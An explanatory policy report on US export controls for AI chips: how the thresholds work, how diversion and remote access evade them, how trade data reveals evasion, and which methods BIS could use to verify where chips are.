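# How governments can tighten AI chip export controls quickly and measure their impact

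## Chip export controls and the agency that runs them

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many governments apply such rules to weapons and to dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides on licenses and investigates violations.

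Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of multiplications on many chips at once. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials justified the controls by arguing that models trained this way can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips in order to overtake the militaries of the United States and its allies. In comments on the first rule, one member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap American companies left. Both arguments are predictions about the controls' effects and can't be checked by reading the rules.

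*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created the chip controls and took effect in stages from October 7, 2022. The October 2023 rule, in force from November 17, 2023, rewrote the test for which chips are controlled and widened the list of countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It covers foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and it requires a license for chips going to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. Because of an executive order, the 2026 rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, where older rules use "AI", but this wording does not change which chips are meant.

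### What a license requirement does

A license requirement restricts exports without banning them. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which approves the application, denies it or returns it without action. The chance of approval depends on a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials start by assuming they will deny the application, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200, a powerful chip designed by the American company Nvidia, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review when the buyer is in China. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has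 shipped to customers for use in the United States. The same chip sent to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

That last case can arise because the EAR cover much more than exports from the United States. A license requirement can also apply to a reexport from one foreign country to another, a transfer between owners within a foreign country, or goods made abroad. Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020) describes two grounds for controlling a foreign-made product: it may contain more than a set share of controlled American content, or its maker may have used certain controlled American technology to produce it. Lawyers call the second ground the foreign direct product rule, and Washington uses it to control chips made in Asia. The 2026 rule kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison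 Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Which chips count

The EAR list AI chips under entry 3A090, and most of the work in that entry falls to a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

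TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps (A × B + C), in trillions per second, summed over all its processing units. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Anyone with a datasheet can calculate the score by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several formats, the highest score counts.

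Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's H100 at 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,980 by the bit length, 8, gives 15,840, more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which a chip falls under the strictest part of the entry regardless of its other features.

Datasheet figures can overstate a chip's performance under the rule. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The rule counts only the full ("dense") calculation, which runs at half that rate, so the H200's TPP is about 15,832. Using the advertised figure would give 31,664 and wrongly suggest that the chip exceeds the 21,000 limit in the January 2026 policy.

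The entry has a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimeters. BIS added it in 2023 to keep buyers from getting around the TPP limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", according to the National Law Review.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368. 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* lists its performance density as 2.9. A data center chip needs a license for some destinations if it meets any one of four tests.

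| Test in entry 3A090 | The H20's result |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Far below |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP too low by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Density too low by 0.3 |

The H20 meets none of the tests for export control, though it comes close on two. It has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), and its memory is faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35). TPP includes neither memory size nor memory speed, although memory speed matters a good deal when a trained model is answering users.

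### Item, user and use

Entry 3A090 is an item control, which applies based on what the chip is and where it is going, while a user control applies based on who the buyer is. The best-known user control is the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign organizations to which specified exports need a license that officials usually refuse. A broader one covers any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that this control has applied since November 2023 even when the company's office or data center is outside China.

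A use control depends on what is done with the chip. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. Legally, the rule covers companies from any country under a US arms embargo or from Macau, and it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

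Controls on items, users and uses require officials to find out very different things. Officials can tell from a datasheet whether an item is covered. To apply a control on a user, someone has to trace who owns the buyer, possibly through several shell companies. A control on a use depends on facts that may not exist until months after the sale.

### Who decides

BIS has two main halves, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the body that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Export Administration reviews license applications, writes regulations and works with other governments on common rules. Export Enforcement employs special agents who investigate violations. End-use checks also belong to the enforcement side. These are visits or inquiries, made either before a license to see whether the buyer is genuine or after shipment to see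 whether the goods are where they should be. (A newer office deals with foreign threats to American communications networks, which is a separate job.)

BIS shares licensing decisions with other agencies. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can each review an application and recommend approval, denial or return without action, and if they disagree, the case is escalated through a dispute process. Several agencies also review additions to the Entity List. Other government bodies can also draft a rule in place of BIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the November 2026 rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

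License reviewers at different agencies do not all see the same information. BIS prepares reports on how risky a foreign buyer looks, but GAO found that it keeps them on a classified site that few people at Defense and Energy can open, and that Energy officials do not always know a report exists. Reviewers told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying a license just to start the dispute process, because that was how they could get the information. Defense officials also identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions the agencies had agreed on. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licenses and said those conditions were repetitive or did not apply.

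### One shipment, from designer to data center

Suppose a data center company in Malaysia wants 100 servers, each with eight H100s. Nvidia designs the chips and a contract factory makes them. BIS rules already apply at the factory, which must presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled unless it has specified evidence to the contrary, such as performance figures from a designer that BIS has approved. For some other designers, the factory must also report information to BIS.

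The chips then go to a server builder. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, name Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and trace the routes from there. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the builder. Others buy through a handful of large distributors, which rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply resellers, many smaller firms around the world. The Malaysian order goes through a distributor and then a reseller.

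The government gets its best information about shipments at the border. Since November 2026, a shipment to Malaysia has needed a license unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one, in which case the exporter must report the sale. A license application names the parties and the quantity. If the servers leave from the United States, the exporter must also file the shipment's details electronically beforehand, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all read them. But if the builder assembles the servers in Taiwan and ships them directly to Malaysia, there is no such filing because nothing leaves the United States.

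Sales after that are harder to trace. The distributor sells to a reseller, who may sell to another. The EAR still bind each of them, foreign or not, but their records are kept abroad, and BIS may have no practical way to obtain them without the local government's help. Nvidia and the server builder are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. They may not deliberately avoid that knowledge, and they must ask questions when they see warning signs.

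Once the servers are in the data center, nobody has a general duty to keep an inventory for BIS, except data centers in a special pre-approved program, which report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the agency's records can show how many chips went to a customer over time, but not how many are there now. An end-use check could establish the number on the day of the inspection, if the inspectors are thorough enough. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Under the alleged scheme, non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers filled the racks after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

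The last party is the customer who rents the machines over the internet and never deals with customs. The 800 chips in this order total about 12.7 million TPP, so renting all of them to a Chinese company would cross the new threshold. BIS would probably learn of the rental only if the data center or one of its suppliers checked the customer and reported what it found.

### Four ways to defeat a control

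One way around a threshold is to redesign a product to fall just under it. Nvidia answered the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips and reduced performance. The 2023 rule covered both by dropping link speed from the test, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* recounts, and Nvidia moved on to the H20. All of this was legal, because Nvidia designed its chips to comply with the rule in force.

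Diversion is the illegal practice of sending a controlled chip to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared or licensed. It often involves transshipment, or routing the goods through a third country. The alleged Super Micro scheme is an example.

With remote access, a Chinese company rents chips in a third country and uses them over a network, without moving them. Whether this broke any rule before November 2026 is disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies may also respond to the new threshold as they did to the old one. It applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, so several unconnected sites could apparently each rent out 750 H100s and stay below it.

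The remaining way is domestic substitution, in which Chinese buyers turn to Chinese chips. A domestic chip can beat an American one on TPP, the official measure, and still be a poor replacement for it. Huawei's Ascend 910B has a TPP of over 5,000, more than twice the H20's. Yet according to a forecast from the H20's early days, relayed by TechPowerUp, Chinese companies would buy over a million H20s and only 550,000 of the Huawei chips. The two orders would have roughly similar total TPP, about 2.4 billion for the H20s and 2.75 billion for the Ascends. Buyers still had reasons to prefer the H20. According to Tom's Hardware, it did better on real work than domestic chips, and most big Chinese cloud companies depended on Nvidia's software.

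An agency that caught every smuggler would therefore still have three other problems, and it needs more than investigators to deal with them. State capacity here means a government's ability to detect, decide, act and learn. Detecting is noticing that chips or computing power are reaching people the rule was meant to exclude. Deciding is getting the departments to agree on a response, and acting is putting it into force, whether as a new rule, a refused license or a prosecution. Learning is finding out whether the response worked, which officials can do only by comparing the result with a counterfactual, or what would have happened without the response. Which step is hardest depends on the route around the controls. Redesigned chips are easy to spot because Nvidia publishes its specifications, so the hardest step is deciding how to respond, while diverted chips are hard to detect in the first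 place.

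## Finding evasion in trade, company and product data

Analysts looking for diverted chips mostly work with records made for other purposes. Customs services record shipments to charge duty and publish statistics. Companies register their owners because the law requires it, and research firms take chips apart to sell the findings to the chip industry. Analysts use these records to try to produce leads, meaning named companies or shipments suspicious enough for an agent to investigate.

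### Records from before and during the journey

The earliest record is the license application, which BIS receives before anything ships. BIS handled more than 40,000 applications in 2023, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). A smuggler has little reason to apply, though a front company posing as a genuine buyer might. An approved license is also weak evidence that any chips shipped. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* that exporters use only about half of the licenses they get.

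Analysts use exporters' electronic filings to see what left the country. Exporters usually file between one and 24 hours before departure, according to Shipping Solutions. A filing gives the names and addresses of the parties, the description, quantity and value of the goods, their customs code and the license authority. It also gives the export control number "when required", according to BIS's *The Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing to the Automated Export System (AES)*. Exporters don't have to file for many shipments worth less than $2,500 unless the goods need a license, and they may leave out the control number for goods on the lowest tier of control. A government notice, *EEI Filing Requirements to China, Russia, or Venezuela*, describes how BIS tightened both exemptions for those three countries in 2020, but the change doesn't cover shipments declared for other countries, such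 as Malaysia.

The larger gap, already seen with servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, is that Commerce Department data cover only direct exports from the United States, according to *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Borman recalled that BIS gained a good understanding of what was leaving under its licenses only in George W. Bush's second term, and said the "next inflection point" would be knowing what leaves third countries.

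Foreign customs statistics fill part of that gap. A few weeks after each month ends, China publishes the value of its imports by type of good and country of origin, but without company names. For some countries, analysts can buy individual shipment records from commercial vendors, but the coverage is patchy and the declarations can be false. CSIS describes Russian buyers who had controlled goods labeled as something else, or who imported finished products and removed the parts they wanted.

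### Records of companies and finished products

Corporate registries, which list directors, shareholders and addresses, are the usual way to find out who is behind an unfamiliar buyer, but they go out of date quickly. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while uncovering one may take years. Once BIS suspects a company, its analysts need weeks or months more to gather the evidence to add it to the Entity List, and by then the owners may have registered another.

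In a teardown, technicians open a finished product and identify the parts inside from their markings and circuitry, so they don't have to rely on declarations that could be falsified. According to CSIS, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and communications systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, of which at least 80 were subject to US export controls. Parts in one cruise missile appeared to date from 2018 and 2019, four years after the first round of controls. Somebody had scratched the markings off some components to hide their route. The method's main weakness is that it can show that a part arrived without showing who sent it. It also works only after the buyer has built the part into something.

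Companies have an incentive to report problems themselves, and sometimes they do. The German manufacturer Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy after it cooperated and agreed to pay $36 million, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. The case involved sensors and software, not AI chips, but it shows how slowly such cases can move. Bosch made unlicensed shipments to the Chinese technology company Huawei from September 2020 to September 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026), and the penalty came in June 2026, almost six years after the first shipment. Companies also can't report violations they don't know about, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's biggest contract chipmaker, has warned that it cannot guarantee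 where its chips end up.

Reporters can reach people who would not talk to an export control officer. *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, a set of slides by Coyne, the director of BIS's Office of Technology Evaluation, bases its account of how smuggling works largely on stories from Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. Chinese resellers told journalists that they used companies registered outside China to buy Nvidia servers from firms in Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan. They said these firms, some of them authorized Nvidia customers, bought servers for themselves and resold a portion. Customs data doesn't show such arrangements, but the informants are anonymous, and officials can seldom check what they say. Public documents can provide more direct evidence. CSIS reports that researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 24 contracts that the Chinese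 military and state-owned defense companies had awarded for AI systems, and that nearly all the chips they could identify were American designs.

Intelligence can in principle fill any of these gaps, since an intercepted message may reveal the intended user before the goods ship. How often this happens is secret. Officials from other agencies told CSIS that outdated systems at BIS made it hard to exchange vital information. Secrecy also limits how officials can use a tip. Prosecutors need evidence they can present in court, so an analyst may have to find the same fact again in a public record.

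### The BIS customs figures

Coyne's slides, which are undated but use figures up to January 2025, contain a rare public example of BIS analysts checking trade data for signs of diversion. The analysts compare one month with another for three trade flows. Two are Chinese imports after the October 2023 rule, and the third is American exports under a customs code that has existed only since January 2024.

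| Flow | First month | Last month | Rise on the slide | Rise recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports from Vietnam, HS 8473.30 (computer parts, including graphics processors) | $334 million (Nov. 2023) | $658 million (Dec. 2024) | 91.4% | 97.0% |
| Chinese imports from Malaysia, HS 8471.50 (processing units, including AI servers) | $33.6 million (Nov. 2023) | $405 million (Dec. 2024) | 1,105.4% | 1,105.4% |
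| US exports to Malaysia, code 8542.31.00.40 (including graphics processors) | $834,500 (July 2024) | $19.7 million (Jan. 2025) | 2,270% | 2,261% |

For Vietnam, a rise from $334 million to $658 million is 97.0% (658 ÷ 334 − 1), and rounding can't explain the difference from the stated 91.4%. A starting figure of $344 million would give roughly that stated percentage, so somebody may have mistyped a digit. The error for US exports is too small to matter.

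The percentages are a poor guide to size. Malaysia's percentage rise is more than ten times Vietnam's because Malaysia started from very little, but in dollars the two rises are close, at $371 million and $324 million a month. The largest percentage rise is in the smallest flow, at $19.7 million. At an assumed price of $25,000 per H100, that would buy about 790 chips, roughly the size of the single Malaysian order described earlier.

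That last flow is tiny because most AI chips never pass through the United States. They are made in Asia, where much of the server assembly also takes place. A jump in American exports to Malaysia could reflect diversion, shipments to a repair center or a delivery to a single customer. A large smuggling route from Taiwan would not change the American export figure at all.

The Chinese import figures are more relevant, since they record goods arriving in China. But there are at least two innocent explanations for the rise. One is that contract manufacturers had expanded production in Vietnam, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand over the previous year, as the slides mention, and when a factory moves from Taiwan to Malaysia, its exports move too. The other is that Nvidia could sell the H20 chip to China without a license throughout 2024, and a server with eight H20s goes under the same customs code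 as one with eight H100s.

An analyst can test these explanations. If factories moved, China's imports from the old location should fall as imports from the new one rise. The average value per unit helps distinguish ordinary servers, which cost several thousand dollars each, from AI servers, which cost several hundred thousand, but it can't reliably distinguish H20s from H100s. Comparing Malaysia's server imports with the capacity of its data centers would show whether there is a surplus that those data centers don't explain. These tests can narrow the search only to a country and a month. To find a lead, an analyst has to obtain shipment records, identify the companies that sent and received the goods, and check them against license files and registries.

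### Why customs codes fit export controls so badly

Evasion is hard to find in trade data because customs officials and export control officials sort goods for different reasons. Customs codes in more than 200 countries follow the Harmonized System (HS), which classifies goods by characteristics such as form, use and composition, according to *Customs tariff classification and the use of assistive technologies*. Export controls on chips depend on performance. HS code 8471.50 doesn't separate servers by the total processing performance (TPP) of their chips, so a server controlled for having chips with a TPP of 4,800 can share the code with an uncontrolled one.

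The mismatch between customs codes and controlled products is especially wide in quantum computing. In September 2024 BIS introduced a control on the cryogenic systems that cool quantum computers, but the nearest customs code its analysts could use covers parts of refrigerators and freezers. Coyne reports that American exports to China under this code fell by 31.8% after companies had to start complying in November, but warns that the result is inconclusive because the code isn't specific enough. The same caution applies to the rises in the AI chip data, though the slides state it less plainly there.

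Coyne recommends better mapping between customs codes and control numbers, and BIS could ask for narrower codes, like those that already exist for American exports of graphics processors. Software might help with the mapping. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the think tank IAPS, tested a language model by giving it descriptions of goods and asking for their export control numbers. The model could search the regulations and combine different parts of them, but it sometimes relied on hints in the descriptions, such as figures that matched a control threshold. Real customs declarations rarely contain such figures, and neither a person nor a model can work out the TPP if the exporter has written only "server".

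### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The largest publicly known failure to detect evasion involved chips that had not yet been built into servers. The US put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020. According to a Reuters account relayed by TechSpot, Huawei then gave chip designs to Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which passed them to TSMC as its own. In South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND estimates that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips that matched the design and probably ended up with Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* puts the total at enough silicon for around a million of Huawei's two-chip Ascend 910C processors, about a year's supply.

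TechInsights, a private Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and recognized a TSMC chip inside. It told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the Commerce Department in early October 2024, a source told The Japan Times (2024). DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports instead that TSMC went to the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor. Both accounts may be true, and in each of them a company, not BIS, noticed the problem first.

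TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct business links with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to clear itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. BIS blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. By April, TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions.

None of these sources had revealed the problem. The chips went from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China, so there was no American export filing. A chipmaker that accepted Sophgo's account of the design would have seen no need to apply for a license. Chinese customs statistics would have shown chips arriving from Taiwan, as they do every month in enormous quantities. Sophgo was not on any list that TSMC's compliance staff would have checked.

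The remaining check was TSMC's own scrutiny of the order, and the official guidance for this was weak. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told chipmakers to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. BIS conceded in its January 2025 rule that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. The design file might have revealed the evasion, but contracts can forbid the factory to study it, and even an engineer with permission may struggle to judge performance from it.

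Senator Jim Banks of Indiana thought BIS lacked commercial teardown data. In a May 2026 letter, published as *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asked whether the agency planned to buy it. A subscription alone would have gained BIS a few weeks at best, because TechInsights alerted TSMC before publishing anything. BIS would have gained more by commissioning a teardown of each new Chinese AI chip as soon as it went on sale. That would still have been too late for the first batches, but perhaps not for the rest of the 3 million.

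An early teardown would also have corrected reports that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had made the chip. Until TechInsights opened the processor, a diversion looked like domestic progress, and anyone judging the controls by what Chinese factories could produce was relying on a false premise. Borman drew some comfort from the correction because, although China "got some things that they shouldn't have", its own factories hadn't made them.

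The January 2025 rule moved the test to facts a chipmaker can verify, chiefly the manufacturing process generation and the number of transistors. Chipmakers must send BIS quarterly reports about some designers, including a questionnaire about the customer. Warning signs include a freight company listed as the final destination and a buyer who seems to be paying too much. Each report is due a month after the quarter ends, so BIS may not learn of a chip sold in early February until May 31.

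BIS tightened the test again in November 2026 by narrowing the ways chipmakers could clear chips from designers BIS had not vetted. TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers, which could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). A broad test catches more disguised AI chips but also stops many ordinary ones.

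### Matching companies, and the arithmetic of false alarms

The same trade-off arises when analysts search for front companies. The basic technique is entity resolution, which means working out whether records with different names refer to the same company or to related ones. CSIS gives the example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that looks legitimate until analysts compare its record with that of a company that supplies engines to the Russian military and has the same phone number.

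The analyst, or more often a program, first standardizes the names so that different spellings, translations and endings don't hide a match. Senate staff who examined the BIS licensing database in 2024 found that a search for "Inc." could miss a company entered as "Incorporated". The program then compares addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, directors and owners across registries, shipping records and lists of restricted companies. It also traces ownership upward through any shell companies.

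Some matches are stronger evidence than others. Two firms with the same mobile phone number are probably connected, but sharing the address of a company-registration agent means very little, because thousands of unrelated businesses may use it. Even a strong match is only a reason to investigate. Technology suppliers told CSIS that their software flags suspicious activity and leaves the investigation to people.

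The share of those flags worth investigating depends heavily on how rare diversion is. Suppose BIS screens 10,000 foreign buyers, of whom 100, or 1%, are diverting chips. The program flags 90% of the diverters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest buyers. These numbers are invented, and a real screening program might do worse.

| | Diverting | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
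| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged companies, or about 15%, are diverting anything. The program is fairly accurate, catching 90 of the 100 diverters and wrongly flagging only 5% of honest buyers. But there are 9,900 honest buyers, so that 5% comes to 495 companies. If only ten of the 10,000 companies were diverting, under 2% of the flagged companies would be.

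About 25% of BIS end-use checks end with an unfavorable or unverified result, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. This is the best available real figure. If a quarter of all buyers were diverting, 86% of the flags would be correct. But 25% is almost certainly too high for buyers in general, because BIS doesn't choose whom to check at random, and "unverified" includes companies that officials couldn't find or whose goods they couldn't trace.

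A second clue greatly reduces the share of honest companies among those flagged. If the analyst keeps only the flagged companies that also placed an order far too large for their business, and this test has the same error rates as the first, about 81 diverters and 25 honest companies remain. Roughly three in four of the remaining companies are then diverters. However, the two tests together miss 19 of the original 100 diverters, up from ten with the first test alone. The calculation also assumes that the two clues are independent, whereas two matches drawn from the same out-of-date registry entry amount to only one clue.

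Whether to require the second clue depends on how many investigators are available. A traveling team of two BIS agents can do 25 to 30 end-use checks in a week, so one team would need about five months to check the 585 companies and about a month to check the shorter list of 106.

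## Checking where exported chips are

Some companies on an analyst's shortlist may be honest, and the obvious test is whether they still have the chips they bought. Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to check this that BIS could have running in about a year. The effectiveness ratings in the table are their judgments, and nobody yet uses return requests or delay checks to enforce export controls.

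| Method | Who can do it | Main cost | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | BIS, the exporter or an outside auditor | Staff time, some of which software could save | Low |
| On-site inspection | BIS or an auditor | Travel and labor | High |
| Remote video | BIS or an auditor | Secure cameras and staff time | Medium |
| Short-notice return | BIS or an auditor picks the chip and the owner ships it | Storage and trained staff at embassies | High |
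| Signal delay | The chipmaker builds it, and exporters or owners run it | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | High |

All five work better with a list of which serial numbers belong at which site. BIS has no such list for most data centers.

### Papers, visits and cameras

To trace documents, an auditor picks some chips at random and follows their paperwork from the factory to the data center. The auditor compares the export license with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of what the chips are for, looking for parties, quantities or destinations that don't match. The auditor then checks the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading that describes the cargo, and the warehouse's log of what arrived. A careless smuggler will make a mistake in some of these records, but an organized one can forge them all. The records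 also tend to end when a foreign reseller takes over the chips.

Before an on-site inspection, the data center sends its inventory, a map of its racks, its shipping logs and the names of the people who will meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory and take photographs stamped with the time and place. They report any discrepancies to BIS for follow-up.

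Serial number labels are easy to forge, so a better test is to switch the chip on and check its identity electronically, which is called attestation. Each advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key that lets it answer a challenge no other chip could answer correctly. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors might read hundreds of labels but test only a few chips this way. A visit can be worthwhile even without an inventory, because inspectors can see that a small office doesn't contain 10,000 working chips.

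Inspectors can check chips by video instead of visiting. Fixed cameras can watch the racks continuously, or an employee can carry a camera around while an inspector on the call chooses which rack to open. AI can now generate live video of a data center that doesn't exist, but inspectors can make this harder by asking for something unpredictable, such as having the employee hold up a code they have just sent. They can also require cameras that prove their identity cryptographically, and have each one placed in view of another so that any tampering is seen.

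### Sending a chip back

Alternatively, BIS could pick a serial number at random from a central registry and tell the owner to send that chip to the nearest US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chip and send it back. If the chip reached them late or not at all, BIS would investigate.

Pulling a chip out of a server causes little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year, or nine in every 2,000, because of faults. A return program would add only a few more, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement. Most of the burden would fall on the embassies, which would need secure storage and people who can recognize a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

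Meeting the deadline doesn't prove much on its own, because a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours. The owner would therefore have to use an established courier, whose records show where it collected the parcel. An owner could also cheat by moving the serial number to a different chip or sending a replica, but attestation should expose either method. The largest obstacle is that the registry doesn't exist yet, and filling it would require help from foreign resellers and governments.

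### Timing a signal

A delay check uses the speed limit on signals. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

maximum distance = round-trip delay × signal speed ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 0.01 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China.

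A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, a range that includes part of China, but a chip just across the border in Malaysia could also take that long on a bad connection. An owner can also deliberately add delay by sending the traffic over a longer route. BIS should treat a fast answer as good evidence that the chip is nearby and ask questions when the answer is slow.

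Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could make a chip seem closer than it is by using private high-speed cables. This would fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one that uses the physical limit. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the landmark server. To fool that system, a smuggler would have to take control of the landmark server or extract the chip's key so that a computer in Singapore could answer for it.

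The bigger weakness is that smugglers who divert a shipment on its way to the data center never have to connect the chips to a landmark server. To catch them, BIS would need to know which chips should be online by what date, and follow up on any that don't connect.

Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

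### What happened at Super Micro and Megaspeed

The alleged Super Micro scheme used dummy servers and a fake law firm assistant to try to defeat an on-site inspection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken to China, reports that prosecutors allege the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary. The indictment specifies $510 million worth that reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the intermediary couldn't store or use as many servers as it was buying, and that most of its servers went on to China.

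These are accusations in an indictment, and in September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described the conspiracy as alleged. If the Super Micro allegations are true, requesting attestation from a few of the servers would have exposed the dummies within minutes. In another case, summarized by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), a defendant allegedly helped organize sham inspections while the smugglers relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand.

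Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

The missing chips may have gone to China, but they may also have been in warehouses, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't count. The two figures may also refer to different dates. Epoch AI allows for these other explanations in its model, where the number of chips diverted through Megaspeed can be as low as zero.

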